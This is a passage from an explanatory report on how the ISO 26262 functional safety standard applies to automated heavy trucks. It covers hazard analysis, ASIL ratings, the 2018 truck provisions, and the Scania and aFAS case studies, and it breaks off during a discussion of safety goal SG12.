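# Functional safety of automated heavy trucks: what ISO 26262 requires and where it stops fitting

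## Automated trucks and how ISO 26262 works

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a steering motor that turns the wheels without a command or a brake controller that stops responding. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011, adapting IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), added requirements for trucks, buses and trailers and remains current. A revision is under way, and the timetable in *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the consultancy Omnex, lists the formal draft for the end of 2027 and the third edition for the second quarter of 2028.

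ISO 26262 is not law in the European Union or the United States, but it can affect a manufacturer's liability. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that an EU manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault. Some countries, including Germany, excuse a manufacturer that can prove the defect was impossible to avoid or discover with the state of technology at delivery. For functional safety, ISO 26262 more or less represents that state of technology. In American courts, a manufacturer has a stronger case if its safety work met or exceeded industry best practice.

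The first edition of ISO 26262 dealt with systems such as airbags and stability control in vehicles with human drivers. An automated truck may have no one in the cab, or someone who is not watching the road.

### Who responds to a fault at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Engineers describe how much of the driving a system does using the six levels, 0 to 5, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. The computer steering a loaded tractor-trailer could lose power while the truck is travelling at 80 km/h on a motorway at night.

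A Level 2 truck steers, accelerates and brakes itself, but the driver watches the road throughout and has to take over at once if something goes wrong. The driver may get no warning beyond the feel of the wheel.

At Level 3 an automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task. The person in the cab may look away from the road but must be ready to take over. The J3016 table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* calls this person the "fallback-ready user", who must respond to requests to intervene and to failures elsewhere in the vehicle that affect the driving, such as a burst tyre. The user does not have to spot a stopped car that the sensors missed. So when the steering computer fails, the ADS issues a request to intervene, and some other part of the truck has to hold the lane until the user's hands are on the wheel. What happens if the user does nothing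 depends on the design. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the 2021 edition of J3016 clarified that a Level 3 system may have some automated fallback. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 car, gives the example of a traffic-jam system that stops in its lane when the driver ignores the request.

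A Level 4 truck must handle the failure without human help. The ADS must bring the truck to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes. It must do so whether the cab is empty or holds a sleeping passenger. The ADS may drive only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 ADS has no such limits.

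### Item definition and hazard analysis

Development under ISO 26262 follows a V-shaped model. Engineers start at the top left with a description of the function and work down to increasingly detailed safety requirements. They build the hardware and software at the bottom, then test each level on the way up the right side.

Engineers begin with the item definition. An item is the system, or group of systems, that provides a function at the level of the whole vehicle, and it needs at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. For an automated motorway truck, the item might be lane keeping, with cameras, a control unit and a steering motor. The definition records what the function should do, its limits and which other systems it exchanges signals with.

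An omission from the item definition affects every later step. In an example from Werling and colleagues, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction unless the item definition requires the vehicle to adapt its speed to bad road surfaces. Without that requirement, no later step will produce a safety requirement about potholes. ISO 26262 takes the intended behaviour as given. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from a design that works exactly as specified.

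The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which uses several terms with fixed meanings. A malfunction is a failure of the item, or behaviour that departs from the design intent. A hazard is a potential source of harm that a malfunction causes. Harm means injury to people, so a wrecked trailer or ruined load does not count by itself. A hazardous event combines a hazard with a driving situation. For example, the truck steering too hard is a hazard, and it becomes a hazardous event when combined with driving at 80 km/h beside a coach.

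The most detailed public example of a HARA across the automation levels concerns light vehicles and uses the 2011 edition. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, worked through a generic lane-centring system for the US road safety agency NHTSA. They found five hazards:

- too little steering, so that the vehicle leaves its lane;
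- too much steering, with the same result;
- unexpected loss of the function;
- a botched handover between the driver and the system;
- interference with other vehicle systems.

They then combined these hazards with 48 driving situations, defined by speed, road type, whether the driver was manoeuvring and whether pedestrians were present.

### How a hazardous event gets its rating

Every hazardous event gets three ratings. Severity (S) is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure (E) is how common the driving situation is, not how often the fault occurs. Controllability (C) is how well the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time.

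| Rating | Severity | Exposure, as share of operating time | Controllability, as share of people who could avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low | Simply controllable: 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1% | Normally controllable: 90% to 99% |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium: 1% to 10% | Difficult to control or uncontrollable: under 90% |
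| 4 | (no such class) | High: over 10% | (no such class) |

Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the development has to be, from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level below A is QM (quality management), which means ordinary development quality is enough. The standard uses a lookup table to assign the level, but Schildbach shows that adding the ratings gives the same result. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives QM, as does a zero in any rating, whatever the sum.

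A truck that steers too hard at motorway speed could hit another vehicle and kill someone, so severity is S3. Long-distance trucks spend far more than a tenth of their hours on motorways, so exposure is E4. If fewer than 90% of drivers could recover, controllability is C3, and the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D. If the malfunction is instead a slow drift that practically any attentive driver would correct, controllability is C1, and the sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which gives ASIL B. Severity and exposure are the same in both cases, so the ASIL differs only because of what someone in the cab can be expected to do.

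Becker and colleagues show the same effect across the automation levels. With an attentive driver at Level 1 or Level 2, four of their five hazards were rated ASIL B and the fifth, excessive steering, was rated ASIL D. All five were ASIL D at Levels 3, 4 and 5, and also at Level 2 when the analysts assumed a driver who had stopped paying attention. Werling and colleagues describe how designers of driver assistance handle excessive steering. A driver cannot control a violent steering movement even with both hands on the wheel, so designers limit how hard the system can steer. The limiter needs no complex perception, which makes it simple enough to build to ASIL D. Any drift still possible within the limit is gentle enough for the driver to correct, so it usually rates C1 and often ends up as QM. This approach fails from Level 3 upwards because no driver is reliably there to correct the drift.

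Speed also affects the ASIL rating. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) rates eight hazardous events for driverless delivery vehicles in a depot. It rates uncontrolled driving at high speed as ASIL C, but keeping the vehicles to controlled low speeds lowers most of the safety goals to QM.

Two competent teams can disagree on the ratings, partly because the guidance is thin. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) points out that the exposure examples do not show how to combine several factors, and that it is unclear how to build the evidence for a controllability rating. The percentages are also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers would cope, an engineer must test 29 randomly chosen drivers, and all of them must cope. For 99% of drivers, the number is 299. In practice, most ratings must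 rest on judgement and comparison with similar systems.

### Safety goals and the time available

For each hazardous event with an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement that specifies what must not happen but not how to prevent it. One ASIL D goal for the truck could be to prevent steering that takes the vehicle out of its lane. A goal that covers several events takes the highest ASIL among them.

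A safety goal usually comes with a safe state and a time limit. The safe state is an operating mode without unreasonable risk that the item enters after a failure. The time limit, called the fault-tolerant time interval, is the shortest time from when a fault occurs to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detecting the fault and reacting to it must together take less time than this interval.

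A truck 2.55 metres wide in a 3.75-metre lane has 60 centimetres to spare on each side. If a fault makes it drift sideways at half a metre per second while it is travelling at 80 km/h, it crosses the lane marking after about 1.2 seconds and 27 metres. An electronic monitor that detects the fault within a tenth of a second has ample time to correct it, but a person may not. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a lane-departure alert, and others in which drivers took around ten seconds to return their attention to the road. At 80 km/h, the truck travels more than 220 metres in ten seconds.

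For most driver-assistance functions, the safe state is "off". The system shuts down and warns the driver, who carries on driving. Schildbach calls this a tacit assumption of ISO 26262. A driverless truck on a motorway has nobody to take over if the steering shuts down, so some functions have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault.

### The functional safety concept and ASIL decomposition

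The functional safety concept turns each safety goal into requirements and assigns them to parts of the architecture. Typical requirements are to check the camera signal for plausibility, detect a failed controller, warn the driver, and decide which command wins when two systems ask for different steering. Becker and colleagues derived 47 functional safety requirements from their five goals, and 26 more from outside the strict ISO 26262 process. A requirement inherits the ASIL of its goal, or the highest ASIL if it serves several goals, and the requirements derived from it inherit that ASIL in turn. One ASIL D goal can therefore require ASIL D work on many components.

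ASIL decomposition is the permitted way to reduce that burden. If two elements can each fulfil a requirement without the other, engineers may split it between them and develop each to a lower ASIL. For ASIL D there are three permitted splits:

- one element at ASIL C and the other at ASIL A;
- both elements at ASIL B;
- one element at ASIL D and the other at QM.

If QM counts as 0 and A through D count as 1 through 4, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level. The documents show the original level in brackets, so B(D) means "developed to B, as part of a requirement that was D".

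The split is valid only if the elements are sufficiently independent. If a truck has two steering controllers, each at B(D), and both draw power from the same battery, a drop in voltage stops both, and the second cannot take over from the first. ISO calls this a common cause failure. It also gives a less obvious example, in which a system compares two temperature sensors and raises an alarm if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors fail in a way that keeps their readings close together, the alarm never comes. The search for such problems is called dependent failure analysis, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes as looking for single events or causes that could defeat a required independence. Likely candidates would be a shared software library or a cable duct that carries both signal lines.

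Decomposition lowers the rigour required in developing each element. That rigour mainly protects against design errors. Decomposition does not apply to the requirements for random hardware failures, so two B(D) controllers together still have to meet the hardware target for ASIL D. Confirmation reviews, audits and assessments also stay at the ASIL of the safety goal.

### Technical concept, software and validation

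The steps so far do not depend on particular hardware. In the technical safety concept, engineers combine the functional requirements with an actual design and assign each resulting requirement to hardware, software or both. Some of the components already exist. For example, a supplier may sell a control unit as a safety element out of context, meaning that its developers worked from documented assumptions about the vehicle instead of designing for a specific one. The truck maker then has to check that those assumptions hold.

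Unlike hardware, software does not wear out or fail at random. Its errors come from a wrong specification or a coding mistake, so they are there from the start and appear whenever the right conditions occur. Duplication helps little, because separate teams writing the same program independently tended to make the same errors in research that Schildbach cites. Werling and colleagues note that there is also no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. ISO 26262 therefore sets methods for specifying, coding, reviewing and testing software rather than a failure rate, with requirements that get stricter as the ASIL rises. If several programs share one control unit, all of them must meet the highest ASIL present unless the engineers can show freedom from interference, for example with protected memory areas and a watchdog that monitors the timing of each task.

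Going up the right side of the V, engineers verify each stage against the requirements opposite it. Finally, they validate the whole vehicle, checking whether the finished truck achieves its safety goals and whether those were the right goals. One way to do this is to inject faults on a test track. A truck can pass every component test and still fail validation, for instance if the steering monitor reacts within its specified time but a loaded trailer swings further than anybody assumed.

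### What the hardware targets mean for a fleet

The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. It expresses failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. The main target limits how often random hardware failures may violate a safety goal, averaged over the life of the item. Two further measures give the share of faults that the architecture either makes harmless or detects, one for single faults and one for latent faults, which do no harm until another fault occurs.

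| ASIL of the safety goal | Violations from random hardware failures | Single-fault measure | Latent-fault measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Under 10 FIT (one in 100 million hours) | 99% or more | 90% or more |
| C | Under 100 FIT (one in 10 million hours) | 97% or more | 80% or more |
| B | Under 100 FIT (recommended) | 90% or more (recommended) | 60% or more (recommended) |
| A | No target | No target | No target |

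A single component can use up the entire ASIL D budget of 10 FIT. If a processor suffers dangerous faults at a rate of 1,000 FIT and its safety mechanisms catch 99% of them, the remaining 1% comes to 10 FIT, which leaves nothing for the sensors, the wiring or the steering motor. In Schildbach's example, a ready-made control unit with a documented rate of 3 FIT leaves roughly 7 FIT for everything else.

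A fleet of ten thousand trucks that each drive 3,000 hours a year accumulates 30 million hours annually. At one violation in 100 million hours, the target permits the hardware to violate a given ASIL D safety goal about once every three years across the whole fleet. At the ASIL C rate, it would be three times a year. A violation does not always cause a crash, since the lane next to the truck may be empty.

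These figures are for a single safety goal. Becker and colleagues' system has five ASIL D goals from Level 3 upwards. If a truck had five such goals and different faults violated each of them at the maximum rate, the fleet could see 1.5 violations a year. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risk of the system as a whole.

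The calculation also covers only random hardware faults. It excludes a software bug that steers every truck in the fleet towards the same badly painted exit, and a failure of the cameras to recognise a pedestrian. Schildbach considers the target rates too high in themselves for the public to accept automated vehicles, though systems developed under ISO 26262 do far better than their targets in practice.

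### The disagreement about driverless vehicles

Engineers disagree about how much of this process still works when no driver is there to notice and correct a fault. The process relies on the driver for more than the C rating. Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a thesis written in collaboration with the truck maker Scania, describes the human driver as the fallback on which manufacturers usually rely for failures that nobody anticipated. Automation removes that fallback while making the vehicle's electronics much more complex. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), three of whom work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, keep the S, E and C ratings and add evidence on whether the vehicle can hand control to a backup system within the fault-tolerant time interval. Werling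 and colleagues go further. They think that the existing standards alone cannot show a Level 3 system to be safe, so although they develop hardware and software according to ISO 26262, they judge the complete vehicle by its estimated rate of injuries.

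## What changed when the standard was extended to trucks

ISO 26262 has covered heavy trucks only since December 2018. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), applied to series-production passenger cars with a gross mass of up to 3,500 kg, less than a tenth of what a loaded tractor-trailer can weigh. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which contains a marked-up comparison of the two editions, shows that the second covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. The second edition also added requirements for trucks, buses, trailers and semi-trailers, and separate ones for motorcycles.

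The new edition exempts systems and components that were already in production or under development when ISO published it. If a manufacturer later alters one of these, the standard applies to the alteration, and the engineers tailor the safety process to what they are changing. A driverless truck could therefore combine a new ADS with a braking system that nobody has assessed under ISO 26262.

### The provisions for trucks

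The method of item definition, HARA, safety goals and ASILs stayed the same. Most of the additions deal with how companies build, sell and convert trucks.

| Place in the 2018 edition | Subject |
|---|---|
| Part 1, definitions | Base vehicle, body builder, body builder equipment, complete vehicle, rebuilding |
| Part 3, clause 6.4.5 | Handling truck and bus variants in the HARA |
| Part 3, Annex B | Examples for rating severity, exposure and controllability |
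| Part 8, clause 15 | Connecting a vehicle to an application outside the standard |
| Part 8, clause 16 | Integrating safety-related systems developed under other standards |

A truck often leaves the factory unfinished. The manufacturer builds what ISO calls a base vehicle, which may already have everything needed for driving, including the engine, steering, brakes and cab. A body builder then adds a cargo box, cement mixer, dump bed or snow blade to make the complete vehicle. Rebuilding has its own term because a truck may get a different body years later, when its use changes.

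ISO 26262 does not cover the added machinery itself, so clause 15 of Part 8 deals with the boundary between that machinery and the truck. Suppose the controller of a dump bed sends the engine a request to run faster to drive a hydraulic pump. If the request arrives while the truck is moving in traffic, the truck could accelerate. The truck maker does not control how the body builder writes its software, but it can program the engine to reject such requests above walking pace and tell the body builder about the limit.

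Clause 16 covers the opposite case, in which a truck maker uses a safety-related system developed outside ISO 26262. A typical example would be a component that its supplier developed under the more general IEC 61508. ISO lists both clauses among the supporting processes of Part 8.

Truck variants complicate the HARA. Embitel's *Functional Safety Compliance for Trucks and Buses*, a guide from an engineering company that sells functional safety services, lists the base vehicle type and its use among the factors that affect the ratings. A tractor brakes and corners quite differently without a trailer than when it is pulling 25 tonnes of freight. Engineers cannot repeat the whole analysis for every combination of engine, axles, trailer and load, but if they analyze only one typical truck, they could miss the most dangerous variant.

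### Why the rating examples needed to change

Analysts rely heavily on the standard's examples when they choose S, E and C ratings, and examples written for cars can mislead them about trucks. *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems* (Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone, 2021) analyses platoons of two or three tractor-trailers that follow each other closely under partly automatic control. It reproduces example tables from ISO 26262 that are still written with cars in mind. These tables base exposure on how often a situation occurs, which is an alternative to basing it on the share of operating time. They list "trailer attached" next to "roof rack attached" under E2, the class for situations that most drivers meet a few times a year.

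Rating driving with a trailer as E2 is reasonable for a family car, but every vehicle in the platoons was a tractor with a semi-trailer, so the correct rating would be E4. For a malfunction with severity S3 and controllability C3, E2 gives a sum of 8 and ASIL B, while E4 gives 10 and ASIL D. An analyst who copied the example would therefore set the ASIL two levels too low.

The severity examples have a similar problem. They include collisions with "another passenger car" at very low, low and medium speed, which implies that the vehicle under analysis is also a car. If a car hits a stationary car of the same mass at 20 km/h and the two lock together, the struck car ends up moving at 10 km/h. If a 40-tonne truck hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car at the same speed and they also lock together, the car ends up moving at more than 19 km/h. Its occupants undergo almost twice the change in speed, so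 a collision speed that justifies S1 when a car hits another car may be too high for S1 when a truck hits one.

### What truck companies told Battelle

*Functional Safety Research Considerations for Heavy Vehicles* (Kellom, Monfalcone and Pape, 2020) is the best public account of how the truck industry worked before the extension. The research institute Battelle carried out the study for NHTSA between September 2015 and August 2016, when the second edition was still a draft, so its account of that edition is a forecast. NHTSA did not publish the study until 2020, when the second edition was already in force.

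The researchers searched the literature from 2006 to 2016 and found about 25 relevant abstracts. They then interviewed ten organisations by telephone for around 45 minutes each: three makers of medium and heavy vehicles, three suppliers, one vehicle body builder and three organisations representing users. Many of the published projects had some connection to Volvo, which was also a subcontractor on the study, so the literature reflects Volvo's practice more than the industry's.

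The interviewees said that customers decide much of a truck's design. A fleet buying a tractor may choose the engine, transmission, axles, brakes and safety systems, often from competing suppliers, and the specification can run to five pages and include the mattress in the bunk. Sales are also much smaller, with Americans buying about 415,000 medium and heavy trucks in 2014, compared with more than 16 million cars and light trucks. A truck maker therefore has many more versions to analyse and fewer sales to pay for the work. In Automotive IQ's *Daimler Trucks NA on ISO 26262 developments*, a Daimler Trucks North America engineer also named product variation and business models as influences on safety management.

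Trucks also drive much farther than cars. According to Kellom and colleagues, a heavy truck covers 100,000 to 200,000 miles (160,000 to 320,000 km) a year and more than a million miles over its life, while a typical car covers 150,000 miles in eight years, or about 19,000 a year. A truck that covers 150,000 miles a year therefore drives eight times as far as the car. If a situation is equally common per mile for both vehicles and a car driver meets it three times a year (E2), the truck driver meets it twice a month (E3), and the ASIL can rise by one level.

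Trucks run for more hours than cars over their lives, so the same hourly limit on hardware failures allows a higher lifetime risk per vehicle. A truck that drives a million miles at an average of 50 mph runs for 20,000 hours. At the ASIL D limit of one violation in 100 million hours, about one such truck in 5,000 would violate a given safety goal at some point in its life. For a car that drives 150,000 miles at an average of 30 mph, the figure is one in 20,000.

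A truck's use can also change during its life. A long-distance tractor may move to regional work after its first owner sells it, and a refuse truck may lose its compactor and become a delivery truck. Either change can invalidate an exposure rating or a braking assumption in the original HARA, and the company making the change may have had no part in that analysis.

Despite these differences, Kellom and colleagues report a view among suppliers that ISO 26262 could apply to heavy vehicles "with little modification". Few interviewees thought that trucks needed a different approach to functional safety. Many companies already used hazard analysis and failure mode and effects analysis, a method that examines how each part can fail and what would follow. Two suppliers still worked to IEC 61508. One thesis in the literature search, on an engine brake controller at Volvo, similarly found that the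 hardware could comply without much new equipment. It recommended a second switch that could disable the actuator after a fault.

Ten interviews can show which practices exist and which problems people in the industry notice, but not how widespread an opinion is. Even if Battelle had picked ten companies at random and all ten had agreed, up to a quarter of all companies could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. The "little modification" remark came from suppliers that sold to both car and truck makers and already applied the standard to some extent. They had reason to want a single process for both markets. They were also comparing human-driven cars with human-driven trucks. Their experience supports the decision to keep the same method for conventional trucks, but it is hardly evidence about trucks with nobody in the cab.

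### Components designed before anyone knows the truck

Kellom and colleagues conclude that the variety of uses and the supply chain are the two factors that most call for a distinct approach to trucks. A car maker normally starts the hazard analysis and then gives the supplier a detailed list of requirements. The supplier may never see the full analysis or learn everything its component will do. The two companies record who does what in a development interface agreement, and the car maker remains responsible for vehicle-level safety.

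In the truck industry, the supplier often sees a need, designs a braking or steering product and only then offers it to truck makers. It therefore has to guess at the requirements and develops the product as a safety element out of context, which Part 10 of ISO 26262 permits. The truck maker later compares the supplier's safety requirements with those from its own analysis to check that they are adequate. Part 8 also has a clause on distributed development, which according to ISO's contents list covers topics from choosing a supplier to agreeing on responsibilities for production, service and decommissioning.

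A hypothetical brake control unit switches off electronic braking and lights a dashboard warning when it detects a fault in itself. The driver can still stop the truck, because the pedal also sends compressed air to the brakes through a backup circuit. The supplier documents the assumption that a driver is present, will notice the warning and will press the pedal. On that basis, the supplier rates the loss of electronic braking S3, E4 and C2, which add up to 9, and so develops the unit to ASIL C.

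The maker of a conventional truck has a safety requirement that the vehicle can still stop after any single brake fault. The supplier assumed that a driver would see the warning and press the pedal, and the maker accepts the unit because its truck will have a driver. The maker of a driverless truck has the same requirement, but its truck has nobody to do either. Controllability therefore becomes C3, which raises the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability classes to 10 and the requirement to ASIL D.

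Developing the same unit to ASIL D would not solve the problem. It would still switch itself off after a fault, as designed, leaving the truck with only a backup circuit that needs a foot on the pedal. The truck maker needs a second way to apply the brakes that the ADS can command electronically and that has its own power supply. It also needs the first unit to report the fault to the ADS in a message, since nobody is in the cab to see a dashboard light.

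In this example the truck maker can find the problem because the supplier wrote the assumption down. A supplier that has only sold to makers of conventional trucks may think the presence of a driver is too obvious to mention. The truck maker then has to find the assumption by examining the design, for instance by asking what happens after each warning if nobody responds.

### Scania's fuel gauge

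Scania treated a fuel gauge as safety-related. If the gauge shows too much fuel, or the low-fuel warning fails, the engine can stop unexpectedly. The driver then loses power-assisted steering, and the truck may stop in heavy traffic. ISO 26262 covers the gauge because the danger comes from a malfunction in an electronic system, even though that system neither steers nor brakes.

In an early trial at Scania, the thesis *Development of a Collision Avoidance Truck System from a Functional Safty Perspective* applied parts of the standard's January 2011 final draft to a driver-assistance system for a Scania vehicle. In 2012, researchers from Mälardalen University and Scania tried to assemble a safety case for the fuel-level system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Industrial Experiences of Building a Safety Case in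 Compliance with ISO 26262*, by Dardar, Gallina and colleagues, reports the results.

The system used three electronic control units. One calculated how much fuel the engine was burning. A second combined that figure with the reading from a sensor in the tank to estimate the fuel level, and a third displayed the result. The researchers studied the company's development process, interviewed the employees who built the system, and compared the available documents with those the standard required.

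Scania already had much of the ordinary engineering evidence, including requirements, an item definition, an analysis of failure modes, simulations of driving uphill and downhill, and test reports linked to requirements. It had also used model checking, a method that searches a mathematical model of the system for violations of its requirements. But nobody had assigned ASILs, written safety goals, or systematically traced each hazard through the requirements to the design. The researchers did this and added mechanisms for handling faulty input signals and a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a dangerous outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A second hazard analysis found no new hazards.

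The trial suggests that a capable truck maker could have most of the engineering in place and still lack much of what ISO 26262 requires. Dardar and colleagues counted almost 100 work products required for full compliance, even for a fairly simple system. They published only part of the safety case and took a definition of "acceptably safe" as given. The trial therefore tested whether Scania could collect and organise the evidence, but not whether the evidence was good enough.

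Westman and Nyberg later worked out the requirements for the same function, down to the software, in *A Reference Example on the Specification of Safety Requirements using ISO 26262*. The safety goal is that whenever the parking brake is off, the gauge must show either less fuel than the tank holds or an obviously invalid reading below zero. The safe state is a parked truck. The goal depends on five assumptions about the rest of the vehicle and the people using it. One requires the fuel sensor to be accurate to within 10%. Another makes the driver responsible for not refuelling while the parking brake is off, because the system assumes that the level changes only as the engine burns fuel.

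In a driverless truck, someone else, probably the depot staff, would have to take over that responsibility. The safety goal would also need rewriting, because an impossible gauge reading is no protection without a driver to see it. The unit that estimates the fuel level already sends an error code over the truck's network when it has no valid estimate. An ADS could use that code, but its developers would have to specify what the truck should do next.

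### Series production and small fleets

Both editions apply only to series-production vehicles, and the scope clause gives no minimum number of vehicles. This leaves some doubt about whether the standard covers fleets of a few dozen driverless trucks, which are often conventional tractors with added sensors and computers.

EU vehicle-approval law offers a rough guide to what counts as a prototype, although it does not settle the scope of ISO 26262. The European Union (2024) lets a manufacturer seek individual approval for a prototype that it uses on the road under its own responsibility, provided that it designed and built the vehicle for a specific test programme. The rule depends on the vehicle's purpose, regardless of fleet size. Ten trucks built to test a new steering system would fit the description quite well, but ten that haul freight for paying customers every night would be much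 harder to describe as prototypes.

Because prototypes are outside the standard's scope, a company can put one on the road without claiming compliance, so others need to ask what it did instead to make the truck safe. If the company starts with a series-production tractor, the original maker's safety work may cover the steering and brakes as designed for a driver, but it does not cover the commands the new computer sends them.

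A few years of driving by a small fleet cannot replace missing development evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a truck meets the ASIL D hardware target, an operator would need about 300 million driving hours without a violation. A hundred trucks that each drive 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years to reach that total.

ISO 26262 lets manufacturers use a service record as evidence through a proven-in-use argument. This argument applies only to a system whose definition and conditions of use are identical, or very nearly identical, to those of one already in operation. A brake unit may have worked for hundreds of millions of hours in conventional trucks, but always with a driver there to respond to its warnings. Its record is still useful evidence of how often the hardware fails, but it cannot show that a driverless truck will stop safely after a failure.

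## The case for keeping the ISO 26262 method and narrowing the driving task

Much of the difficulty in applying ISO 26262 to driverless trucks comes from the breadth of the driving task. One response is to keep the method and narrow the task. A truck that only follows a work vehicle along a hard shoulder at jogging pace needs a short item definition, meets few kinds of situation and can stop whenever something goes wrong, so engineers can run an ordinary HARA on it. If the HARA produces a safety goal that nobody knows how to meet, they remove the part of the task that led to it and repeat the analysis until the function can meet its safety goals.

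Schildbach argues that an automated vehicle has to cope with every kind of road, weather, animal, driver and equipment failure, so the list of requirements in the item definition becomes very long and may never be complete. Restricting the vehicle to specific, well-defined environments keeps the list finite. Schildbach proposes this for only some of the difficulties with the item definition, which is one of nine problems in the paper. Another is that engineers cannot easily verify machine-learned software against a safety goal, which calls for new test methods. Schildbach also expects vehicles at Level 3 and above to get the worst controllability rating, C3, almost everywhere, and therefore high ASILs.

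Supporters of narrowing the driving task can claim more than Schildbach does, because doing so also changes the ratings. Low speed reduces severity and gives other people time to react. A restricted place makes some dangerous situations rare. A company that keeps the method can also keep buying ASIL-rated parts from its usual suppliers.

### A driverless truck on the hard shoulder

The German project aFAS tested this approach on a real truck. When road crews mow the verge or clean the hard shoulder of a motorway, a protective vehicle with a large warning board drives behind them. Trucks sometimes crash into it. Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, call these crashes a major cause of death among German road workers. The project set out to remove the driver from the protective vehicle.

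The truck maker MAN led the consortium. The suppliers ZF TRW, WABCO and Bosch Automotive Steering took part, along with the Technical University of Braunschweig, Karlsruhe University of Applied Sciences, the road authority of the state of Hesse and Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute.

Stolte, Reschka and colleagues set out the plan early in the project, in *Towards Automated Driving*. They doubted that a worker riding in the vehicle ahead could keep watching the protective truck for a whole shift, so the design could not depend on supervision, which made it a Level 4 system. The partners used ISO 26262 even though it did not yet cover trucks, partly to prepare for later series development and partly to find out whether it suited driverless vehicles. They already agreed that the standard was not sufficiently designed for systems that face an open-ended set of situations.

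The truck has four operating modes:

| Mode | What happens | Distance to the work vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Manual Mode | A worker drives the truck between the depot and the site | Normal driving |
| Safe Halt | The truck brakes to a standstill and stays there | Not applicable |
| Follow Mode | The truck follows the left-hand marking of the hard shoulder, using a camera and radar | About 90 m |
| Coupled Mode | The truck copies the movements of the work vehicle, received by radio, and ignores lane markings | About 10 m |

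Follow Mode is the normal working mode. Coupled Mode is for places where an acceleration or deceleration lane interrupts the hard shoulder, and it keeps the two vehicles close together so that other drivers do not try to pass between them. The design speed is 10 km/h with a tolerance of 2 km/h. Nolte and colleagues trace the 10 km/h limit to the UN steering regulation, R79.

The truck goes into Safe Halt when the operator orders it, when a component fails, or when conditions exceed what the system can handle, such as when bad weather degrades the camera. Safe Halt brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which stops the truck from 12 km/h in about 1.4 metres. The truck then stands on the hard shoulder with its warning board lit. Nolte and colleagues say the project was possible because standstill was a safe state everywhere, and that a vehicle with a wider range of functions may have no state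 that is safe in every situation.

The partners also had to decide what the item included. They could count the sensors, computer, steering and brakes as one item, or count only the added electronics and treat the steering and brakes as separate items. The truck would be the same either way, but the first choice would set stricter hardware-failure targets because failures in all the parts would count toward the same limit. For the HARA, they limited the item to the decision-making unit, which they called the AFA Logic, and passed the resulting requirements on to the parts connected to it.

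### Repeating the analysis until it fits

Companies normally keep their HARAs confidential. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues published theirs row by row, with a reason for almost every rating, in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017). Nolte and colleagues count 59 hazardous scenarios and 17 safety goals.

Each round of the analysis followed the usual HARA steps, from listing the functions to writing safety goals. The team could then start another round with either an *item refinement* or a *safety refinement*. An item refinement changed what the truck was supposed to do, usually by removing something. A safety refinement left the function alone and split a hazardous scenario into more precise ones, so that engineers could build a system that met the resulting goals.

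The biggest item refinement removed a manoeuvre in which the truck would leave the hard shoulder for the right-hand lane to get round an obstacle, such as a broken-down car. Stolte and colleagues report that the manoeuvre was too technically difficult for the project's resources. Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (roughly, "special demands of automated driving on design"), add a second reason. Without the manoeuvre, every crossing of the lane marking in Follow Mode is a fault, so the safety concept can forbid it. If the truck sometimes had to enter the right-hand lane, some part of the system would have to decide, in moving traffic, whether each crossing was acceptable.

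The safety refinement concerned safety goal SG12, which requires the truck not to cross that same marking, the edge of the hard shoulder. In an early round, the goal covered every way of crossing, including a sudden turn at full steering lock that would carry the truck across several lanes of fast traffic. Such a turn could kill people (S3), could happen on any working day (E4) and would give other drivers little chance to react (C3), which together give ASIL D. The sensors, the AFA Logic and the steering all help keep the truck on the shoulder, so all three faced high ASIL ratings.

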